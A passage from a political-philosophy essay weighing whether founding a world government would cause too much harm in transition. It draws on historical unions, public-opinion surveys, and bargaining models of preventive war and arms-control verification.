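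Thorstad doubts that so many future lives are at stake. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that reducing existential risk is less valuable when the risk is high, even though it seems more urgent, because people who survive one catastrophe are likely to die in a later one. Jebari and Adler illustrate this with Ord's figure of one in six per century. If the risk stayed at that level, there would be an 84% chance of extinction or collapse within a thousand years, and humanity would survive about five more centuries on average. With 8 billion births a century, extinction now would mean the loss of about 40 billion future lives rather than 800 billion, and the break-even time would be about four years.

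Four years is still short, but the figure depends on a risk reduction that nobody knows how to measure. According to a summary of his paper on mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk, Thorstad thinks leading models omit relevant quantities and so overstate, by many orders of magnitude, the value of reducing the risk.

The value of preventing extinction now therefore depends on whether the risk will be low later. Jebari and Adler defend the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is unusually high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. They think a world system of governance would cause much of this fall by making war between great powers less likely and ending the arms races in which those powers neglect safety. They think it would also make it easier to act together against pandemics and climate change.

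Thorstad briefly considered world unity and thought its effect would be modest. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a government responsible for everyone would have only about twenty times as much reason as the US government to prevent extinction, which he did not find reassuring. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending the rivalry between states, not from giving a government more reason to prevent extinction. That seems right about arms races, which can be dangerous even when every government involved wants to survive. It is less clear for asteroids and volcanoes, where rivalry is a smaller part of the problem.

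If they are right, the value of an authority could far exceed that of the lives it saves in its first century, because it would also make a long future possible. But they are describing a system that develops out of trade, common institutions and the needs of states, and they do not weigh the harm of imposing one. The case for haste is that, at Ord's rate, humanity has about a 31% chance of extinction or collapse during the 200 years that Wendt thinks a world state may take.

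### The valley of transition

People may refuse a change that would eventually make them better off because it would first make them worse off. Przeworski called this period of loss the valley of transition. He argued that even if socialism would satisfy workers' material needs better than capitalism, workers who cared only about those needs might not choose it. If their living standards fell during the change, they would be worse off for years than under capitalism. Workers who wanted continual improvement would not begin the change under democratic conditions, or would not complete it.

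Przeworski expected a valley because owners would react before the new system was ready. Those who expected to lose their profits would stop investing and send their money abroad, some before the election. Workers would need time to learn to run the economy, and he thought changing social relations beyond ownership would take at least a generation. A transition to world government could have a similar valley. States that expected to lose their armies might build them up first, and the common authority would need time before it could protect anyone.

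In the earlier inequality, H is everything people lose in the valley compared with the baseline. The valley ends when conditions under the authority become better than they would have been without it, but the break-even time comes later, when the gains have made up for all the losses. A government could therefore be right that its plan will eventually do more good than harm and still lose an election at the bottom of the valley.

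How bad conditions get during the transition also affects its chance of success. If voters turn back halfway, they suffer most of the harm and get none of the benefit. Przeworski thought that a democracy would probably turn back and that only a dictatorship over the workers could prevent this. That is hardly a solution for world government, because rulers powerful enough to force humanity through the transition might be impossible to remove afterwards.

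Whether people attempt a transition depends on their alternatives. Przeworski argued that workers who can rely on employers to keep a bargain do best by limiting their wage demands in return for investment. If they cannot rely on it and are already militant, they may do better to seize the whole enterprise. If states are similar, they will find a forced union less attractive when treaties are dependable than when treaties are broken. Przeworski also noted that people lose nothing by attempting a transition if they are already as badly off as they would be at its worst point. This fits Saint-Pierre's view that the best time to found a federation is just after a major war.

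The comparison has limits, because Przeworski's workers would suffer for a time and then enjoy the improvement. People who would die in a founding war have an even stronger reason to refuse the transition, because they would never benefit from it.

Experience with a smaller version of a new system could make people more confident about the final result. *Berkeley Seminar, Envisioning real Utopias, session 7* makes this point about alternatives to capitalism, but adds that people might still learn nothing about how severe the losses during the transition would be or how long they would last. Similarly, a successful regional union might show that common institutions can work without showing how a nuclear power would react to an order to disarm.

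### When nobody can estimate the harms

Estimates of even a familiar danger can vary widely. Shulman and Thornley quote the engineer Martin Hellman, who put the yearly risk of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, arising from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, at between 0.02% and 0.5%. If such a war killed 5 billion people, an authority that prevented it would save an average of between 1 million and 25 million lives a year. With the same founding war as before, the break-even time could range from 8 to 200 years. The harm of the founding war is at least as hard to estimate, since nobody has tried to unite a nuclear-armed world by force.

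The philosopher Mathias Risse, whose argument Miklós and Tanyi discuss, argues that people cannot form a clear idea of a world completely unlike their own, so they do not even know which outcomes they should be assigning probabilities to. His example is Marxism, whose followers had a picture of the future but could not foresee what would happen when they put it into practice. Risse concludes that it is irresponsible, and therefore immoral, to advocate a change to such a world. Miklós and Tanyi reply that he has not shown a world state to be so different from existing institutions that nobody can assess it. They add that a series of small reforms could eventually produce a very different world. They do accept that advocates of radical change have more to justify.

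Someone who maximises expected value averages the possible outcomes, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the authority would prevent 500,000 deaths a year and a 10% chance that it would prevent 8 million. The average is 1.25 million, and the break-even time falls from 400 years to 160. Under this rule, she should make the attempt if she expects the authority to last more than 160 years, even though her decision depends on an unlikely outcome. The rule uses whatever evidence she has, but a small change in a guess about an extreme outcome can reverse the decision.

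Maximin, the strictest form of precaution, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however improbable that outcome is. If the danger is ordinary war, maximin rules out a war to found a world government if that war might become nuclear. If the danger is extinction, it gives no clear answer, because humanity might die out whether or not anyone tries to found a world government. A milder version of precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a dangerous change. This also rules out the founding war, but it doesn't account for the risks of the present system.

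Another approach is to prefer reversible steps and delay irreversible ones. Governments would try treaties, inspections and limited common institutions first, and put off war until they know more. Miklós and Tanyi's preference for gradual reform fits this approach well, since governments can stop after any reform that turns out badly, unless that reform has given someone the power to keep them from stopping.

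The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the lives lost through delay. In the example of ordinary wars, waiting ten years loses an expected 1.25 million lives. Waiting is worthwhile if there is more than a one in forty chance that a peaceful route will appear in that time, so that a war that kills 50 million people is no longer needed. In the extinction example, waiting ten years loses an expected 20 million lives, so the chance would have to be more than two in five. According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger. If the hypothesis is true, the expected loss of life from delay could rise sharply as that technology approaches.

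## Whether states have ever united without force

The premise of the transition objection is that only force or upheaval can establish a global authority. Rousseau believed this about Europe because he thought its princes would never agree to a federation. Nobody has established a global authority, so the evidence must come from smaller unions and theories about how a larger one might form.

### Four routes to a common authority

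States can come under a common authority in four main ways. In conquest, one state defeats the others and rules them. In dominance, one state is so much stronger than the rest that they accept its terms without first being defeated. In a negotiated union, governments agree on a constitution and hand over power all at once. In a gradual transfer, they hand over power one task at a time, perhaps without intending a full union.

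Conquest and dominance both depend on force or the threat of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American writer James Burnham thought a world state could arise only through imperial conquest. He was wrong only if states can also form one through negotiation or a gradual transfer of authority.

Miklós and Tanyi's *Institutional Consequentialism and Global Governance* lists catastrophe as a route to global authority, alongside conquest, contract and step-by-step reform. A catastrophe may make governments willing to negotiate an authority, though it does not create one by itself. If a war breaks out for other reasons and the survivors then form a union, the war's deaths are not transition harm, even if the union could not have formed without the war. The need for an upheaval might therefore not be a reason to oppose the union that follows.

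Miklós and Tanyi also report an objection by Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, to creating a world government by contract. Bull thought the contract would be worthless because states would have to sign it before any authority existed to enforce it. But governments keep many treaties that nobody enforces. Bull's objection is more convincing when applied to disarmament, because a state that disarms first is defenceless if the others cheat.

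### The United States and Switzerland

The American union of 1787 is the best-known case of states uniting by negotiation, without military force. The thirteen states already belonged to a confederation whose rules allowed changes only by unanimous consent. Despite this rule, the Constitution provided that it would take effect once nine states had ratified it. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32 after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

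The US Constitution harmed enslaved people, who had no say in it. To win over the southern states, the drafters counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress, and required free states to return people who escaped slavery. Nearly 700,000 people were enslaved in the United States in 1790. Creating a union peacefully can therefore still do harm if the bargain worsens or prolongs an injustice.

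The Constitution did not settle whether a state could leave. Eleven states tried to in 1860 and 1861, mainly to protect slavery, and the civil war that followed killed between 620,000 and 750,000 soldiers, about 2% of the population. If the union was complete by 1790, the war was a breakdown of an existing authority, and the founding was still peaceful. If a union is complete only when its members accept that they cannot leave, Americans needed 78 years and a civil war to create theirs. The deaths count against the union either way, as harm it failed to prevent or as harm done in founding it, but only the second view supports the premise that unions need force. The first view seems closer to the facts, because the federal government had collected customs and enforced its laws for seventy years before the war.

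Switzerland's union needed a war, but a very small one. In 1845 seven Catholic cantons formed a league, the Sonderbund, to resist the liberal majority that wanted a stronger central government. The majority ordered the league to disband and attacked when it refused. The war lasted less than four weeks in November 1847 and killed about 100 soldiers. The victors wrote a federal constitution in 1848 and put it into force although six and a half cantons opposed it.

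If a war to unite the world killed the same share of 8 billion people as the Swiss war did, about 330,000 people would die. An authority that prevented 500,000 deaths a year would offset those deaths in eight months. At the American Civil War's death rate, 160 million people would die, and offsetting those deaths would take 320 years. Switzerland shows that force can be necessary without doing great harm. But the federal army was larger than the Sonderbund's, its commander took care to limit bloodshed, and no foreign power helped the Sonderbund in time. A coalition that attacked a nuclear-armed state could not count on any of these advantages.

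### Why Germany became a federation and Italy did not

German unification combined three of the four routes. Prussia fought Denmark in 1864, Austria and its German allies in 1866, and France in 1870–71. The three wars killed roughly 200,000 soldiers, most of them French. After the second war Prussia annexed Hanover and several smaller states. It then organised the rest of northern Germany into a federation it dominated, and negotiated the southern states' entry during the war with France. Bavaria kept its postal service, its railways and peacetime command of its army, but its lower house still accepted the terms with only two votes to spare.

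Ziblatt (2011), in *Rethinking The Origins of Federalism*, concludes that federations do not arise only by voluntary contract and that coercion also plays a part. He asks how a state can be strong enough to force others into a union yet accommodating enough to leave them some of their powers. He compares Germany with Italy, which the kingdom of Piedmont united between 1859 and 1861 and then governed from the centre. He argues that the smaller German states had parliaments and civil services that could raise taxes and keep order, so Prussia could leave much of the governing to them. Most of the Italian states collapsed as Piedmont advanced, so it had nobody capable of governing on its behalf.

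If the same holds on a larger scale, a power that united the world might leave well-organised countries largely to themselves and rule the weakest ones directly. People in countries with failing governments would then have the most to fear from a forced union, though they might also benefit most from a working government.

### The European Union

The European Union was formed by treaty, without force. Six states agreed in 1951 to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, and in 1957 to create a common market. Over the following decades the members added an elected parliament, a currency that most of them share, and many common laws, which their courts must apply even when they conflict with national law. Twenty-seven states now belong. When the United Kingdom left in 2020, nobody tried to stop it by force. Failed attempts at closer union have also caused no deaths. In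 1952 the six founders signed a treaty to create a European army, but the French parliament rejected it two years later.

A defender of Rousseau's premise can reply that the upheaval came before the union. The Second World War killed more than 50 million people, tens of millions of them in Europe. In 1951 West Germany was still under Allied occupation, so it gave up little independence by joining as an equal and stood to gain a lot. The United States also protected the founding states with its troops and helped pay for their rebuilding.

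This explains well why the union began when it did, but those deaths are not transition harm, because nobody fought the war to create the European Union. Not every member needed a war to persuade it to join. Sweden, which stayed neutral in both world wars and had been at peace since 1814, joined in 1995.

The example's other weakness is that the union has no army to coerce its members and relies on money instead. When Poland disobeyed the European Court of Justice in 2021, the court fined it a million euros a day, and the European Commission deducted the unpaid fines from Poland's European funds. Such pressure works on governments that want the funds and the common market, but a government bent on war might accept losing both. Western sanctions did not make Russia withdraw after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, even though they were much harsher than anything the union has done to a member.

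The European Union shows that states can accept a binding authority without being forced to, but not that they would accept one strong enough to disarm them. An authority over trade or carbon emissions might develop on the European model, but one meant to prevent war between great powers would probably need more power than any group of independent states has yet given up peacefully.

### Unions against an outside enemy

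The American political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that federations form only under particular military conditions. Volden (2004) writes in *Origin, Operation, and Significance* that Riker saw federations as bargains among political leaders with expansionist and military concerns. The leaders who offer the bargain want to enlarge their territory without conquest, usually to meet a threat or prepare for aggression of their own. Those who accept it give up some independence for protection or a share in the gains.

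In most of the cases above, the states that united faced an outside threat. Britain still held forts on American soil in 1787, and Spain controlled the mouth of the Mississippi. The southern German states joined Prussia in the middle of a war with France, and western Europe began to unite while Soviet armies stood in Germany.

But leaders can nearly always name some enemy, which makes the theory hard to refute. Riker thought the main threat behind the Nigerian federation of 1954 was the ambition of Ghana and its leader Kwame Nkrumah, although Ghana was then still a British colony. Filippov (2005), in *Riker and Federalism*, observes that scholars tend to reject the claim about military threats and then dismiss the rest of the theory with it. He thinks this is a mistake. A federation can still be a bargain among politicians even if a foreign enemy is only one of the reasons they might have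 to bargain.

A threat alone is not enough to make states unite. NATO's members faced the Soviet Union together for forty years, and each remained a sovereign state. *Alliances Versus Federations* (1994) points out that Riker did not explain why threatened states sometimes federate and at other times only form an alliance.

A worldwide union would have no outside enemy to unite its members, so something else would have to. One possibility is a partial union that starts against a rival bloc and grows. In 1949 Clarence Streit formed the Atlantic Union Committee, which called for a federation of democracies that other nations could join as they became democratic, until it grew into a free world government. The Soviet leadership condemned the plan as a move to strengthen the anti-Soviet bloc. Such a union would give its rivals a reason to arm, and the threat that held it together would disappear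 once the last rival had joined.

A shared danger might also lead states to unite without force. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government that alone would control offensive weapons, because the atomic bomb had made every nation vulnerable. But that danger comes from the same states that are supposed to unite, and each would want to know who would command the common arsenal before it gave up its own.

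In a pandemic, all governments are on the same side. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and in 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in response. The agreement explicitly gives the organisation no authority to change national laws or order lockdowns. Covid-19 did not bring governments close to a union, though a worse disaster might persuade them to give up more power.

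### Kant's league of free states

Kant thought a league could bring peace without becoming a government. In 1784 he had expected the misery of repeated wars to drive states into a federation with a "united power" over them. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he proposed something weaker, a league that "does not aim to acquire any power like that of a state" and only protects its members' freedom. He still considered a world republic the right ideal but thought it unattainable under existing conditions. He preferred the league to a universal monarchy, in which one power has absorbed all the others, because he expected a monarchy of that size to become despotic and then collapse into anarchy.

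Founding such a league would take no force, because states would join it freely. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas interprets it as a stage in the transition to a world republic. If that transition is possible, even a strong global authority could begin peacefully.

A league too weak to coerce anyone may prevent little harm. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations after it condemned the seizure. Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1935–36 despite League sanctions, which did not include oil.

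A league that prevents only a few small wars is still worth having, because setting it up has almost no downside. But if most of the danger remains, most of the case for a world government remains too. Advocates who want to go further have to explain how the league would gain the power to enforce its decisions, and governments that joined because it lacked that power would then have a reason to leave.

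Besides the league, Kant wanted every state to have a republican constitution, because rulers go to war easily when their subjects have no say. Later history gives him some support, since established democracies have rarely if ever fought one another, though scholars disagree about the reason. However, many powerful states are not democracies, and a war to make them democratic would itself cause transition harm.

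### Agencies built task by task

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist who worked in Britain, favoured "a spreading web of international activities and agencies" over a world federation. Under this approach, known as functionalism, governments would create one agency for shipping, another for aviation and another for disease, each with the members and powers its task required. As people came to rely on these services, war would become more disruptive and borders less important. Governments would not have to agree on a world constitution or give up much at once.

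Miklós and Tanyi overstate the World Health Organization's power when they say it can act in an emergency even when member states resist, and can enforce compliance with its rules. It can declare an emergency over a state's objections, but it cannot punish a state that ignores its advice, and many governments closed their borders against that advice in 2020. The World Trade Organization can authorise a wronged state to retaliate with tariffs, but its appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

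Stanley Hoffmann argued in the 1960s that governments would not let cooperation spread from economic matters to those they considered vital, such as defence. The European Union's record mostly supports him, since its members have shared control of coal, trade and money but not of their armies. A functionalist could answer that France and Germany no longer prepare for war with each other, so a common army was unnecessary. This is a fair point about Europe, though American protection also helped to keep the peace there. Trade and shared services are not always enough to prevent war. Britain and Germany were among each other's most important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

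Functionalism offers a peaceful way to create many useful agencies, but it doesn't clearly explain how they would lead to a world government. Miklós and Tanyi suggest that a world government might come about as the unintended result of many smaller steps, much as the present European Union did. They add that the weaker the link between today's institutions and a future world state, the weaker the case for a duty to promote one now.

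Miklós and Tanyi's main practical argument for gradual reform is about legitimacy. People disagree about justice within a single country, and more so across the world, but they may still accept decisions that go against them if they think the procedure is fair. Reformers should therefore often start with the rules about who takes part in decisions and how officials answer for them. For example, Miklós and Tanyi think foreign aid would reduce poverty more if the intended recipients had a say in how agencies such as the World Bank spend it. This change requires no agreement on a world state and gives no one a reason to fight, except a corrupt government that thinks the money is worth fighting for.

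The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes a system of multi-layered sovereignty instead of a world state. People would be citizens of several political units at once, from the local to the global, and no unit would be supreme. Governments might find this easier to accept than a world state because they would keep part of their authority. But the system leaves it unclear who would decide if a national unit wanted to go to war and the global unit forbade it.

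### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Wendt argues that states want others to recognise them as equals, and fight when denied this. Technology makes such fights more damaging and also makes it possible to govern larger territories, so he thinks even strong states eventually find it better to recognise weak ones than to keep fighting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wendt expects this struggle to end as it did among individuals, with a shared identity and finally a state. Its members would settle their conflicts peacefully, defend one another against attack and accept the binding decisions of a common authority.

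Wars would help to drive this process. But states would fight them for their own reasons, not to create a world government, so the deaths would not count as harm caused by the transition.

The evidence that a world state is inevitable is weak. The United Nations had 51 members when it began and now has 193, largely because peoples who wanted recognition broke away from empires and federations and founded states. Wendt could reply that the new states also joined common institutions, but they wanted sovereignty at least as much. The destructiveness of war need not lead to union either. Since 1945 the nuclear powers have responded to it mainly by deterring each other, and they could go on doing so for a long time. Deudney, whose work on destructive technology Wendt used, now regards a top-down world state as impractical and favours arrangements in which states restrain one another without a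 ruler above them.

### Public support for a world government

Rousseau hoped late in life that subjects would one day force their kings to accept peace. Ghassim and Pauli provide the best evidence on public opinion about world government today in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024). Between 2017 and 2021 they surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries with 54% of the world's population. They set quotas to make each national sample representative by characteristics such as age, gender and region.

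Ghassim and Pauli randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. One group gave its opinion of a world government with no further description. Another group read about a democratic world government, in which people would take part through free elections or in other ways. A third read about a world government with the right and power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments handled other matters. Some versions combined the two descriptions, and in the 2021 round some of these used the pandemic as the example of a global issue. People answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

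The table shows the share who supported each version at least somewhat.

| Version of world government | All countries weighted equally | Countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic, global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic, pandemic | 72% | 74% |

Respondents read a randomly assigned version, so the descriptions must have caused most of the difference in support. Majorities in eleven of the seventeen countries rejected a world government when the question didn't describe it. When the question described it as democratic and limited to global issues, only Americans rejected it, by 55% to 45%. Support for that version was 56% in Russia and 58% in Argentina, and ranged from 75% to 82% in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary. Support for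 world government was generally higher in populous countries and lower in rich, free or powerful ones.

Ghassim and Pauli conclude that writers who assume the public opposes world government may be generalising from the United States. Even there, answers depend on the question's wording. Nearly a third of their American respondents gave no answer, and earlier surveys found that most Americans favoured a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global problems.

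These results count against a simple version of the claim that only force could unite the world, because they show that many people like the idea. But they do not measure how much people would give up for it, since nobody in the experiment had to consider surrendering their country's nuclear weapons, paying a world tax or obeying a law that their own country had voted against. About two-fifths of the supporters of the democratic, global-issues version supported it only "somewhat". There also seems to be little public demand for change. In *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, Ghassim found from surveys in 17 countries that most people do not regard global governance as highly undemocratic.

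Governments would also have to consent, and the pattern of public support makes this harder. Support tends to be higher in less free countries, where voters have less influence over their rulers. It is lowest in the United States, which can block any amendment to the United Nations Charter because all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify it. In the other four, support for the democratic, global-issues version ranged from 56% in Russia to 71% in China, but the Chinese and Russian governments do not have to follow public opinion.

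Opinion can also change once a proposal becomes concrete. In late 2004, polls showed that a comfortable majority of French voters supported the treaty to give the European Union a constitution. After a campaign about what the treaty would do, 55% of French voters rejected it in May 2005, and Dutch voters also rejected it three days later. The governments then put most of its contents into the Treaty of Lisbon, which the French and Dutch parliaments approved without another referendum.

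## How an attempt to create a higher authority can start a war

The second premise of the transition objection is that an attempt at world government would do great harm. Anyone who holds it has to explain how governments that would rather avoid a war could end up in one, because the attempt might instead fail without anyone being hurt, as the European constitution did when French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005.

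Writers on international relations offer three explanations. States may fight over who will control the new authority. A state that expects joining to weaken it may fight while it is still strong. And states may refuse the inspections that would let them trust one another, because inspectors could also help an enemy attack.

### The contest for control

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the stronger states are, and the more they threaten one another, the more power a world government would need to control them. But the more power it had, the more reason states would have to fight for control of it. He concluded that the prospect of world government would lead states to prepare for a world civil war.

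According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Waltz expected a world government to pursue its own interests at the expense of the states beneath it, as domestic governments do. A state might therefore try to control the world government purely in self-defence, to keep a rival from doing so.

How much a state would spend on this contest depends on what control is worth to it and how much its spending would raise its chance of winning control. A bloc that could raise its chance from 40% to 60% would be willing to spend up to a fifth of what control is worth. That might pay for a few lobbyists if the centre only sets rules for shipping, or a very large army if the centre alone has nuclear weapons. The rival bloc has the same reason to spend, so much of the effort on both sides would cancel out.

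The American Civil War fits part of this account. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 without carrying a single slave state, and seven of those states left the union before he took office. They had lost control of the central government and feared what it would do to slavery. But they tried to escape from it rather than capture it, and did so long after the country was founded. In 1945, no government prepared to fight for control of the United Nations, which could not coerce any of the great powers. We would expect this from Waltz's argument, because there was little to fight over.

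How much a group gains by controlling the central government also depends on the constitution. After their civil war of 1847, the Swiss gave executive power to a seven-member council instead of a single ruler, and left the cantons in charge of most of their own affairs. The liberal victors held all seven seats until 1891. The Catholic cantons did not start another war, presumably in part because they had lost so little by not controlling the federal government.

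### Why a state might fight before it joins

Even if nobody wants to control the central authority, states may fight because they cannot trust each other's promises. The political scientist James Fearon points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war destroys things both sides value, so they should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting would. One reason they may fail is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides today but one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to.

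He compares states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. A sheriff could protect them both. Without one, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the first betrayal may be fatal. A world government is supposed to be the sheriff, but states would have to disarm before they knew that it could protect them.

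A commitment problem can cause a preventive war, in which the attacker fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose a state has to decide whether to join a union that would disarm it. In each period, the state and the other members divide a prize worth 1, which stands for everything they disagree about, such as land, trade and policy. If the state fought now, it would have a 0.6 probability of winning the whole prize permanently. Once it disarmed, that probability would fall to 0.3. War would reduce the value it receives by 0.1 in every period, whoever wins.

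Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a period. If the state joins instead, the others can give it at most the whole prize in the first period. After that it is weak, and though it can still fight if they treat it badly, fighting would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a period. The others need not offer more than that, so 0.2 a period is all it can count on.

If the state considers two periods, joining is worth up to 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and fighting is worth 1.0, so it should join. If it considers three, joining is worth up to 1.4 and fighting is worth 1.5, so it should fight, and the advantage of fighting grows as the state looks further ahead.

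Advocates of world government can more easily justify the harm of founding an authority if it will last a long time, but a long-lasting authority also gives a state that would be weak inside it more reason to resist.

If the war also takes 0.1 a period from the others, fighting is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to them. Both sides would then be better off with any lasting division that gave the state between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. They fight only because the others cannot commit to keeping it.

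A declining state can be tempted to start a war even if it does not expect an attack, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, in Fearon's words. In a union, that peace could mean being outvoted year after year on taxes or borders. The other members' good intentions today do not remove the temptation, since it comes from their future strength.

Staying out may not protect a state either. If the other states unite and pool their armies, an outsider will also become less likely to win a war against them. French alarm at Prussia's growing power, for example, helped bring about the war of 1870.

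### Guarantees that would change the result

The most direct remedy is to guarantee the state a minimum share. In the example, a guarantee of 0.25 a period would make joining as good as fighting over three periods, and 0.5 would make it better over any length of time. Another remedy is to let the state keep some of its weapons. If it kept enough to have an even chance of winning later, it could count on 0.4 a period. The table shows the most that joining could be worth under each arrangement.

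| Periods | Fight now | Join, no guarantee (0.2 later) | Join, keep some weapons (0.4 later) | Join, half guaranteed (0.5 later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

A state can rely on a guarantee only if it trusts whoever enforces it. If the authority enforces it, the state has to trust whoever controls the authority, which brings back the contest that Waltz described. In March 1861, the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment to protect slavery permanently in the states that had it, but none of the seven states that had seceded rejoined the Union in response.

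Bargaining power also matters. The example assumes that the other members make all the later offers and leave the state with no more than it could get by fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) analyses a version in which the declining side makes the offers and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. After the state disarms, fighting would be worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the others, so they would accept 0.6 and the state could keep 0.4. Joining would then be better for up to five periods, and fighting would be better only from the seventh.

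Powell's general result is that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war when it is bigger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the state's chance of winning drops by 0.3, while the two sides together lose 0.2 a period by fighting. If each side's loss rose to 0.15 and the state could make the later offers, it would do better to join, however far ahead it looked.

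Smaller steps also help. Suppose the state disarms in ten steps over ten periods, and each step lowers its chance of winning by 0.03. By taking the first step, it loses 0.03 in each of the nine periods that follow, or 0.27 altogether. The others can make up for this immediately by giving it 0.77 in the first period instead of the 0.5 it would get by fighting. If they later stop compensating it, it can refuse the next step while it is still nearly as strong as before. The general point comes from another model of Fearon's, which Powell describes. Two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger, and they never fight as long as small concessions produce only small changes in power.

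Fearon mentions another remedy, in which the side gaining strength gives some of it away. European powers sometimes did this by letting their rivals take territory when they gained some themselves. In a union, the members could disarm in proportion, so that none gained on the others. That would solve the problem between the members, but each would still become weaker relative to the central force.

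### Preventive wars in practice

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia was becoming too strong. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself.

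The Winter War of 1939 is closer to the case of a state asked to give up part of its defences. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there after what he had just done to the Baltic states. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit himself to stopping there may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

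None of these wars began as an attempt to create a common authority. They show that the fear of future weakness can help to start wars, but not how often it would do so when states are trying to unite. They also support the case for world government. States fight preventive wars because nobody can enforce their agreements, and an authority that could enforce them would remove that reason. But this commitment problem is also one of the obstacles to creating such an authority.

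The mechanism so far treats each state as a single actor. Powell also describes a country whose ruling faction takes a larger share than its opponents. If winning a war would make the faction more likely to stay in power, it may choose to fight even though the country as a whole would do better under a settlement. This supports Rousseau's view of princes and ministers. A fair offer to the country might not prevent a war if its rulers expected to lose office under the new authority.

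### Inspections that help an attacker

A state would have less to fear from disarming if it could see that everyone else had disarmed too. Parties to an agreement use inspections and monitoring, together called verification, to check that the others are keeping it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that verification often fails because the inspections needed to catch cheating would also reveal too much to an enemy.

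In one model, one state can build weapons and a second wants to stop it. The second state can attack, arm in response, or offer concessions in return for restraint. The first chooses whether to let in inspectors. If it builds weapons secretly, it may succeed before the second state finds out. Inspections make detection more likely, but they may also show the second state where the first is weak.

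Inspections under a deal must be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather break the deal and attack. Suppose a state would cheat unless inspectors had at least a 70% chance of catching it, but any inspections with more than a 50% chance would also show its rival how to destroy the state's missiles. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides, even though both would be better off with a deal.

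Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by increasing inspections until secret arming was no longer worthwhile. The ability to build weapons quickly would give a state an advantage, but it would have the same advantage without a deal, and a deal would save both sides the cost of using that ability. The main results still hold when both sides can arm.

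How severe the conflict is depends on what the agreement limits. Factories that produce the material for nuclear bombs are large and few, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. A ban on turning the material into bombs would be harder to check, because a state could do that work at any of its many military bases. A country with a free press and civilian-owned plants also has fewer secrets to lose than a dictatorship whose army runs the factories.

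Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The obstruction made other governments think he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted thorough inspections because it feared exposing its weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without them. The powers did limit battleships, which they could count without inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

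The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not that fear of inspections caused all of that spending. Leaders may also have had several reasons for refusing inspections. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had been more worried about showing Iran how weak Iraq was. He still feared what inspections would reveal, but to a different enemy.

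Whether arms control is rare depends on what it is compared with. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) counts about 225 agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. But that is fewer than one a year, and the total includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

She also thinks doubt about a rival can make an agreement possible. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat has little reason to negotiate. If a change of leadership lowers that estimate to 50%, a deal with strict inspections may be worth trying. In 1987, American officials were unsure whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Soviet leaders had similar doubts about Ronald Reagan. That December, the two governments signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles.

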